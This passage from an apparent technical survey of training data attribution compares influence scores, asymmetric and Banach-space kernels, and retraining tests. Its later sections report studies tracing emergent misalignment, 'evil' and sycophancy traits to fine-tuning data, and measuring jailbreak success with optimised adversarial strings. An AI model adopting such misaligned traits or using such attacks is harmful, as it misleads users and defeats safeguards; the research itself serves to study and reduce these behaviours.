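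The theory predicts this, but Adam and colleagues do not know whether the model uses separate weights for the tasks. They also gave each task its own input symbols, which makes separation easier.

They then applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier, and 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Images with highly correlated losses often shared a texture, colour or shape. A map of the correlations separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and grouped dogs, birds and insects within the animals. This resembles the concept hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its labels. Adam and colleagues removed links between images with the same label when drawing the map, so the larger groups did not arise simply from those links. An untrained network showed no such structure, and during training the broad groups appeared before the finer ones.

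The map shows which examples the model treats alike, but it could not have attributed anything to particular training examples because all of these images came from the validation set. Adam and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that the kernel reveals correlation, not causation. The ImageNet calculation took three hours on four A100 GPUs, and its results depend on the settings, especially γ.

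### Using two feature maps

A different response is to leave the score asymmetric and use mathematics that allows it, with a separate feature map for each argument:

k(x, z) = φ(x)·ψ(z)

The functions one can learn with an ordinary kernel form a Hilbert space, which has a dot product. Functions built from two maps belong more naturally in a Banach space, which has a notion of length but need not have a dot product. A Banach space of functions is called a reproducing kernel Banach space if a small change in a function changes its value at each point only slightly.

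Shilton, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent in Neural Networks as Sequential Learning in RKBS*, use this idea to describe a training step exactly. They write the change in the output as

change in f(x) = φ(x)·ψ(weight change)

For example, if the weight in the model f(x) = wx + w²x² starts at 0 and changes by δ, the output at x changes by xδ + x²δ². This is the dot product of φ(x) = (x, x²) and ψ(δ) = (δ, δ²). For δ = 1, it gives the correct rises of 2 at input 1 and 6 at input 2. The tangent kernel uses only the first entry of each vector, so it gave smaller rises for this step. Shilton and colleagues do the same for networks of any width by expanding each layer in a power series, which requires smooth activations and a small enough step.

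The second argument of this "kernel" is a weight change, so swapping the two arguments has no meaning. The kernel also doesn't measure how much each training point contributed. Suppose two training points each move the weight by 0.5. Either change alone would raise the output at input 2 by 2, but together they raise it by 6. The remaining 2 comes from the cross term in δ², which depends on both changes. Bell and colleagues' exact formula gives each point a rise of 3, which amounts to splitting the cross term equally.

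One can still form a symmetric kernel from the inputs alone, φ(x)·φ(x′). But Shilton and colleagues note that ordinary learning with this kernel always gives a solution that no weight change could produce. In the example, the solution could multiply φ(x) by any pair of numbers, such as (1, −1), while a real weight change must give a pair of the form (δ, δ²). They prove instead that each sufficiently small gradient step solves a learning problem in the Banach space. They choose the problem's scaling factors after seeing the step, so the result describes the step but doesn't predict it.

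Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, extend the approach to more kinds of network, including ReLU networks. They also find a symmetric kernel whose Hilbert space contains every sufficiently small change in the network, and prove that the tangent kernel is its first-order approximation. As before, the space also contains changes that are impossible for the network.

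For fully connected networks trained by plain gradient descent, they also write the change in output in terms of the training data. The exact formula has terms for single training points and for combinations of them, so a list with one score per training point simplifies the formula unless some rule divides up the shared terms. The formula's kernel depends on the weights both before and after the step. If the step is small enough, one can treat the two sets of weights as equal, which gives a more conventional kernel. Both papers use their results mainly to bound how well networks generalise, and neither tests them as a way to explain predictions.

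### Asymmetric kernels as models

Asymmetry can also be a deliberate design choice. He, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Analysis of Kernel Ridgeless Regression with Asymmetric Kernel Learning*, give each training point its own bandwidth, which determines how far its influence reaches. With one input dimension, the kernel is

k(x, i) = exp(−θᵢ²·(x − i)²)

Suppose training points at 0 and 1 have θ equal to 1 and 2, respectively. The kernel value is 0.37 between a query at 1 and the training point at 0, but only 0.02 between a query at 0 and the training point at 1. Giving each training point its own θ lets a model vary slowly in one region and quickly in another, which a single bandwidth does poorly.

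Two feature maps give two regression formulas, one for each direction of the kernel, and their predictions generally differ. He et al. can use only one formula on new data, because the other needs a bandwidth for the test point. Loss influence has the same problem when the test label is missing, because in both cases training gives each training point a property that a new point lacks.

The prediction is still a weighted sum of kernel values with fixed weights, so each training point's contribution is clear and the contributions add up to the prediction, even without symmetry. However, the standard theory of kernel methods does not apply directly to asymmetric kernels, so He and colleagues had to construct a new function space to analyse their method.

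*Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks* (de la Higuera, Herrera and Velasco, 2026) shows that a Hilbert space of functions with continuous point evaluation always has a kernel and a feature map, but a Banach space of functions need not have either. In a Banach space, the best-fitting function is also not guaranteed in general to be a finite sum over the training points. The paper identifies conditions that restore these properties and shows that networks with a fixed architecture give rise to suitable spaces. It does not analyse how training moves through such a space, so its results don't assign influence to training points.

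Two feature maps alone place almost no restriction on a score, just as tagging each input as training or test does not. So a Banach-space description is useful only when its feature maps have additional structure, as the power series of Shilton and colleagues do.

### The methods compared

The table covers the methods above and, for reference, two earlier scores. For the representers and surrogates, it describes the attribution rather than its symmetric kernel.

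| Method | Symmetric? | Positive semi-definite? | Needs a test label? | Sums to the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula of Bell and colleagues, without tags | no | no | no | yes, with the initial output |
| Loss influence of one small step, sign reversed | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Average of the two output influences | yes | not in general | yes | no |
| Cosine of output gradients | yes | yes | no | no |
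| Fisher kernel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Generalized representers | no | no | no | only with fitted weights, and then to the fitted model's output |
| Tangent-kernel surrogate | no | no | no | yes, to the surrogate's raw score |
| Loss kernel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bayesian influence on an output | no | no | no | no |
| Banach-space account of Shilton and colleagues | not applicable | not applicable | no | gives the exact change in output, but not one share per training point |
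| Kernel with a bandwidth for each training point | no | no | no | yes, for its own model |

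## What the scores can and cannot explain about a model's behaviour

Someone who looks to the training data to explain a model's output may be asking one of three questions:

- Which training points does the model treat as similar to this input?
- Which training points pushed the output up or down?
- Which training points would change the output if someone removed them and retrained the model?

Each question needs its own kind of score, and a training point can come first in one ranking and last in another.

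### One query, three rankings

Suppose the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with half the squared error as the loss. Training starts with both weights at zero, uses infinitely small steps and runs until the weights settle. Three of the four training points share the input (1, 0), and their labels average 3, so w₁ settles at 3. Only the fourth point, d, involves the second weight, so w₂ settles at d's label, 4. At the query (2, 1), the model outputs 2·3 + 4 = 10.

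| Training point | Input | Label | Cosine with the query | Push from one more small step | Change in output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.89 | −2 | +1 |
| b | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.89 | −2 | +1 |
| c | (1, 0) | 5 | 0.89 | +4 | −2 |
| d | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.45 | 0 | −4 |

The cosine compares output gradients, and the push is the output influence per unit of learning rate at the final weights.

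The cosine measures how similar two points are to the model, and it gives a, b and c the same value because the model does not distinguish them. Output influence measures how a training step on one point changes the model's output on another, and loss influence also shows whether that change reduced the loss. Both describe only the next small step, so explaining what happened during training requires a sum over the run. Only retraining without a point can establish the effect of removing it, although influence functions and unrolling can estimate that effect.

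The push is a poor measure of similarity. Points a and c have the same input, but c has a much larger push because the model fits it worse. The push can also miss the effect of removing a point. The model fits d exactly, so another step on d does nothing, but without d, w₂ would have stayed at zero and the output would have been 6. An influence function also scores d at zero, because it too multiplies by d's loss derivative. Similarity is a poor guide to removal as well. Points a and b are among the closest matches, but removing either one changes the output by only 1, since the other points with the same input remain.

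### High scores and close matches

When Bacha and George (2025) tried to explain an image classifier in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, they had trouble separating high-loss training points from close matches. Many of the ten training images with the highest influence-function scores for one test image were atypical and had little visible connection to it. They note that such images, which often have a high loss, tend to appear in the lists for many different test images. Garima and colleagues had the same problem with TracIn.

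The cosine of the loss gradients instead returned images that looked like the test image. Bacha and George connect the cosine to the influence function through relative influence, a method by Barshan and colleagues that divides the influence function by the size of the weight change that the training point would cause. With very strong damping, the inverse Hessian becomes a constant, so the score is the gradient dot product divided by the length of the training gradient. This ranks training points in the same order as the cosine, apart from a sign.

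They also chose the cosine because of tests that Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues published in 2021 in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. Those tests set three minimum requirements:

- The explanation should depend on the model, so it should change when random weights replace the trained ones.
- The training example that scores highest should belong to the same class as the test example.
- When the investigator merges several classes into one before training, the top example should still come from the same original class.

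According to Bacha and George, the gradient cosine met these requirements best among the methods in that comparison.

The requirement about classes is easier to meet for a score that uses the labels. In a two-class model with a single output, the cosine of two loss gradients is the cosine of the output gradients, multiplied by −1 if the labels differ. Two similar inputs with different labels therefore get a negative score and cannot rank first. The requirement about merged classes is more informative, because the labels no longer reveal the original class. None of the three tests measures how a training example changed the model.

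To find which parts of a training image matter, Bacha and George differentiate the cosine with respect to the image's pixels. This gives a map of the pixels that most affect the score. The cosine between the two images' loss gradients is symmetric, but the map is not, because exchanging the images would produce a map of the other one.

To test the maps, they trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 held-out images with the highest cosines. They kept only some of the pixels in each held-out image, replaced the rest with the dataset average, took one training step on the result, and measured how the loss on the test image changed.

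| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, pixels chosen by the map | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The pixels chosen by the map helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. The margins of error may be too narrow, because the 1,000 pairs share only 50 test images. The test also uses a single step, so it supports the maps as an account of pushes but doesn't show whether they also explain the effects of removal.

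In another experiment, they added a red square to the training images of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard method for highlighting the important parts of a test image marked the sheep, since the image had no square. The map of the most influential training image marked the square. This example supports looking at training data, because the feature that misled the network was absent from the image it got wrong.

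### Similar answers, similar topics

In language models, two examples can have similar gradients without being about the same subject. Kim and colleagues scale the loss gradients at both points to unit length before comparing them, and count only the loss on the answer. Their score is therefore a cosine that uses the labels at both points and, unlike the LESS score, is symmetric.

Their figure of about 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same type of answer is a corrected average. They took 64 examples from each combination of benchmark and answer format, averaged the gradient cosines over all pairs between two such sets, and divided by √(c_A·c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each set. If the average between two sets were 0.08 and the average within each were 0.2, the corrected value would be 0.4. The correction treats each gradient as a direction common to the whole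 set plus independent noise.

Kim and colleagues found the result in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights, and at checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of instruction tuning, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. They left out the weights that represent individual tokens, so shared answer words such as "B" could not produce the similarity through those weights.

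But the averages describe whole benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues compare one benchmark in two formats, at most 64 of the 4,096 pairs can involve the same question. Any similarity between two versions of one question, or between two questions on the same narrow subject, would barely affect the average. The study therefore shows that a benchmark's common gradient direction follows its answer format, but a single pair's score may still reflect content.

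The ratios in their analysis of LESS also have to be read alongside the base rates. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the data selected for a multiple-choice target as in the full data, but this raised their share only from about 0.9% to about 3%. For a target with short answers, the ratio was 1.9, but short answers went from about a quarter of the data to almost half. Format clearly affects what LESS selects, though most of the examples selected for the multiple-choice target had some other format.

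Comparing a score with other scores is another way to find out what it measures. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each and applied twelve attribution methods to 1,000 documents per model. Four methods used loss gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models, and three used word overlap.

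Almost all of these scores are symmetric because they are dot products that represent the test and training points in the same way. The method based on LESS is symmetric here because it applies Adam's adjustment to both gradients instead of only the training gradient. The influence function applies the inverse Hessian to the test gradient, but the score is still symmetric when both gradients are of losses.

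Methods that used different kinds of information agreed poorly. The rank correlation between gradient scores and text-embedding scores was negligible, so a document that reads like the query does not necessarily have a high gradient score for it. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low-compute method should replace a compute-intensive one only if both use the same kind of information.

The influence function and plain gradient similarity are both gradient methods, but their average rank correlation was close to zero. Still, one could often use two documents' gradient-similarity scores to predict which one the influence function would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents, though not on the full ranking.

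The design of their prediction test suggests another explanation. For each test example, it fits a single multiplier to the difference between two documents' scores, and the multiplier may be negative. Two methods that ranked all the documents in opposite orders would therefore predict each other perfectly. The accuracy for one test example is about (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is the Kendall rank correlation between the two methods, so an accuracy of 0.75 means that τ is about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is still close to zero, τ is probably positive for some test examples and negative for others. One method could then replace the other only if the user already knew, for each test example, whether to reverse its ranking.

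### Looking for the source of a known behaviour

A stricter test uses a behaviour whose source the investigators control. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with the sentences that show a certain property and one without them. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

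The TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim scores discussed here all use a unit-length loss gradient on the training side. On the test side, they use either the gradient for a correct sentence or the contrast between a correct and an incorrect one. TrackStar and K-FAC also put an approximate inverse Hessian between the two sides, while GradSim compares the gradients directly.

The table gives the best result of the three methods for models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, using the contrast.

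| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | up to 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public texts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 35% |
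| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. But BM25, a standard search method that matches words, found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time. The correct and incorrect sentences differ in a word such as "himself", so searching for that word is enough to find them. BM25 matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the rest.

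A high-scoring sentence that lacks the property may still be one the model could learn something useful from. Many of these sentences contained a related construction, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a query about "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. The retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not which ones mattered or whether the related sentences were among them.

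The evidence is also weaker for facts than for grammar. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on words that need a negation from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the sentences that supported individual facts lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the other. The models had evidently learned many of these facts, or at least how to guess them, from something else.

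The choice of test-side quantity also affected the rankings for some properties. The correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking as the contrast between correct and incorrect sentences for "there" sentences, questions and facts, but not for reflexives or words that need a negation. In those cases, the investigators needed the incorrect sentence to isolate the property.

### A behaviour in place of a test loss

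Some behaviours have no natural pair of correct and incorrect sentences. A tendency to give malicious advice, for example, can appear in many answers, and the loss on any one of them also depends on its topic and wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test loss with a measurement inside the model.

They first find a direction v in the activations of one layer that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. The dot product of v with the activations on a test input measures how strongly the trait is present. The score, up to its sign, is then

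∇(trait strength at x)·H⁻¹·∇ℓ(i)

The score is asymmetric by design because it uses the gradient of the trait strength at the test point and the gradient of an ordinary loss at the training point. Swapping the points would measure how training on the test input affects the trait at the training example, and would require a target answer for the test input. The asymmetry is not a defect, since the investigator only wants to know how training on the training example affects the trait at the test input.

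The choice of target changed which training examples ranked highest. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of four fine-tuning datasets, and the correlation was outside that range on the fourth, which contained bad medical advice. Kowal and colleagues also examined one response to a prompt about revenge. Ordinary influence functions connected it to topics such as legal terms and tax relief, which match incidental remarks in the response. Concept Influence connected it to criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. This is the result one would hope for, but it is a single example.

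Replacing the matrices in the formula with the identity gives scores that are faster to compute. The fastest, called Vector Filter, is the dot product of v with the activations on a training example. It uses no gradients, so it measures only whether the example displays the trait and can miss examples that strengthen the trait without displaying it. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, not counting the Hessian. Vector Filter worked well when the harmful training examples resembled the harmful behaviour, but it sometimes failed when they did not, as with a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics.

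*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) looks for training examples that make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compare the loss gradient of a training example with the loss gradient of a harmful answer. The pairwise score is symmetric, and its label at the test point is the harmful answer. A training example that "helps", in the sense of lowering the loss at the test point, therefore makes the harmful answer more likely.

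They scored each of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by its average similarity to a set of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, where 50% would mean no difference.

This suggests that gradients can connect code to harmful answers on other subjects. But the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not the secure ones, so some of the difference may come from how a model's gradients change on examples it has already learned, whatever they contain. The large gap between the two models is another reason not to expect the same accuracy elsewhere.

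### Word order and the order of the two points

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reports an effect that sounds like asymmetry between test and training points. Training texts had less influence on a model's completion of a prompt when they contained the prompt's phrases in reverse order.

Language models learn to predict each word from the words before it. A text that mentions Peru and then Lima teaches a model to predict "Lima" after "Peru", while a text that mentions them in the opposite order teaches it to predict "Peru" after "Lima". Because the two texts train different predictions, their gradients can have little in common.

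An influence score can depend on the order of phrases in a text even if it is symmetric between test and training points. Suppose texts p and q both mention Peru first, and text r mentions Lima first. The score might be 0.9 for p and q but only 0.1 for p and r. Symmetry requires only that the score for p and r remain 0.1 when r becomes the test text and p the training text, with both texts unchanged. It doesn't require the score to stay the same when the phrases within a text are reversed, because that creates a new text.

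One could test for asymmetry between two texts, p and r, by training on p and measuring the effect on r, then restoring the original weights, training on r and measuring the effect on p. If the training and the measurement both used the loss on the full text, the two effects would be equal for a small step. They could differ if the investigator trained on the loss for every word but measured only the loss on the completion, because each text would then contribute a different gradient as a training text than as a test text.

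### Large contributions that cancel

Even scores that add up exactly to a model's output may explain very little about it, because the sum can consist of many large terms that cancel. The four-point example shows how this happens. The table gives each point's total contribution to the output at the query, measured at two times in the same training run.

| Training point | Contribution by time 1 | Contribution by time 10 | Change in output after removal |
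|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.10 | −18 | +1 |
| b | −0.10 | −18 | +1 |
| c | +5.90 | +42 | −2 |
| d | +2.53 | +4 | −4 |
| Sum | 8.23 | 10 | |

The contributions add up to the output at both times, as they must. Between the two times, the output rises by less than 2, while the contribution of c rises by 36. As in the earlier one-weight example, opposing contributions keep growing after the weights have settled. The statement "c contributed 42 to an output of 10" is therefore correct, but the 42 mostly reflects the length of training.

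The usual reply is that the individual terms do not have to be small or easy to interpret. Retraining can test whether they rank the training points usefully or give the right total for a group. In the example, a, b and c together contribute 6 by time 10, and removing all three lowers the output by 6. The group total is right, although the separate terms are far too large, because opposing contributions cancel within the group. The match is exact here because d uses a different weight. In a real network, the remaining data could partly make up for the removed group.

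Rankings are less reliable. In this example, the contributions by time 10 rank c far ahead and d last, but removing d has the largest effect. The sign of each contribution still correctly predicts the direction of the change. Whether a ranking is good enough therefore has to be checked case by case by retraining, as several recent studies do.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, ranked the examples, and trained again on different parts of the ranking. Removing the top examples substantially lowered the rating that a separate language model gave for the "evil" trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% often raised the rating above that for the full dataset. For insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset was rated about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected part was rated about ten times as high. Concept Influence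 did better than ordinary influence functions on all of these datasets.

On a real collection of conversations with assistants, the advantage was less clear. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a measure of instruction following from 38 to 67 and the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest also brought instruction following to 67, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. The simple gradient-free score did best here, so success in retraining does not show that a score correctly describes how training works. The "evil" ratings were also low throughout, which leaves little room for differences between methods.

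Reddy and colleagues tested a much larger removal. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the highest-scoring fifth. They then fine-tuned three models on the rest and attacked each one by adding strings of characters optimised to make it comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows the results when a language model chose which fifth to remove by reading the examples.

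| Model | Full dataset | Without the fifth chosen by gradients | Without the fifth chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

Reddy and colleagues describe this as a reduction of up to 22%. That figure is relative, and the largest drop is about 11 percentage points. This is still an improvement over removing examples by their visible content, and the models kept most of their abilities. The scores came from a smaller Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, so they were useful for models other than the one that produced them.

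An earlier gradient method by Luxi He and colleagues scores each example by its similarity to unsafe answers minus its similarity to safe ones. In this experiment, it reduced attacks less than scoring by similarity to unsafe answers alone. So a contrast on the test side does not always help, although it did help Sindlinger and colleagues with some grammatical properties.

These results show the effect of removing the whole fifth of the data, but not whether each removed example made the model less safe, or why. Reddy and colleagues found that the removed examples more often contained failed computer programs, simple coding tasks and direct answers. They suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. Another possibility, suggested by the results of Kim and colleagues, is that direct answers resemble the unsafe answers in format. Both could be true. Removing only the direct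 answers and retraining would help separate their effect from that of the other removed examples.

These experiments don't support the exact sum in particular, because neither study added up contributions over a whole training run. Their success shows that gradient-based rankings can be useful for choosing groups of examples, but not that they fully explain a prediction. The exact contribution of a single training example can be a correct record of what the training steps did and still be a bad estimate of what would have happened without that example.

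### What to state alongside the scores

Because so much depends on small choices in the formula, a list of influential examples is hard to interpret without the following information:

- **The quantity on each side.** The test side might be an output, a loss, a difference between two losses or the strength of a trait. The training side might be a plain gradient or an optimiser's update. For text, it also matters which tokens count towards the loss. If there is a matrix between the two sides, the report should name it and give its damping.
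- **The label at the test point.** If the test side is a loss, the report should say which target answer it uses, and if it is an output, which output.
- **The sign convention.** Readers need to know whether a positive score means that training raises the quantity or lowers it, and whether the ranking uses signed values or absolute sizes. Published formulas are not always a safe guide. Bacha and George print relative influence with a minus sign and the cosine without one, so the rankings they describe as similar are reversed as written. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign in the simplified form of their score, so a positive value would literally mean that training on the example weakens the trait.
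- **The checkpoints.** Scores from the final model describe what further training would do, while scores from several checkpoints say more about the training that took place. A report should also say if the gradients come from a different model, as they did for Tulu 3.
- **The normalisation.** Dividing by the length of the training gradient stops high-loss examples from dominating, but it can favour others. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top results for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and they attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

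In the four-point example, the value of +4 is the change in the output at the query, per unit of learning rate, from a small gradient step on c's squared error at the final weights. A positive value means the output increases. The calculation uses no label at the query and no normalisation.
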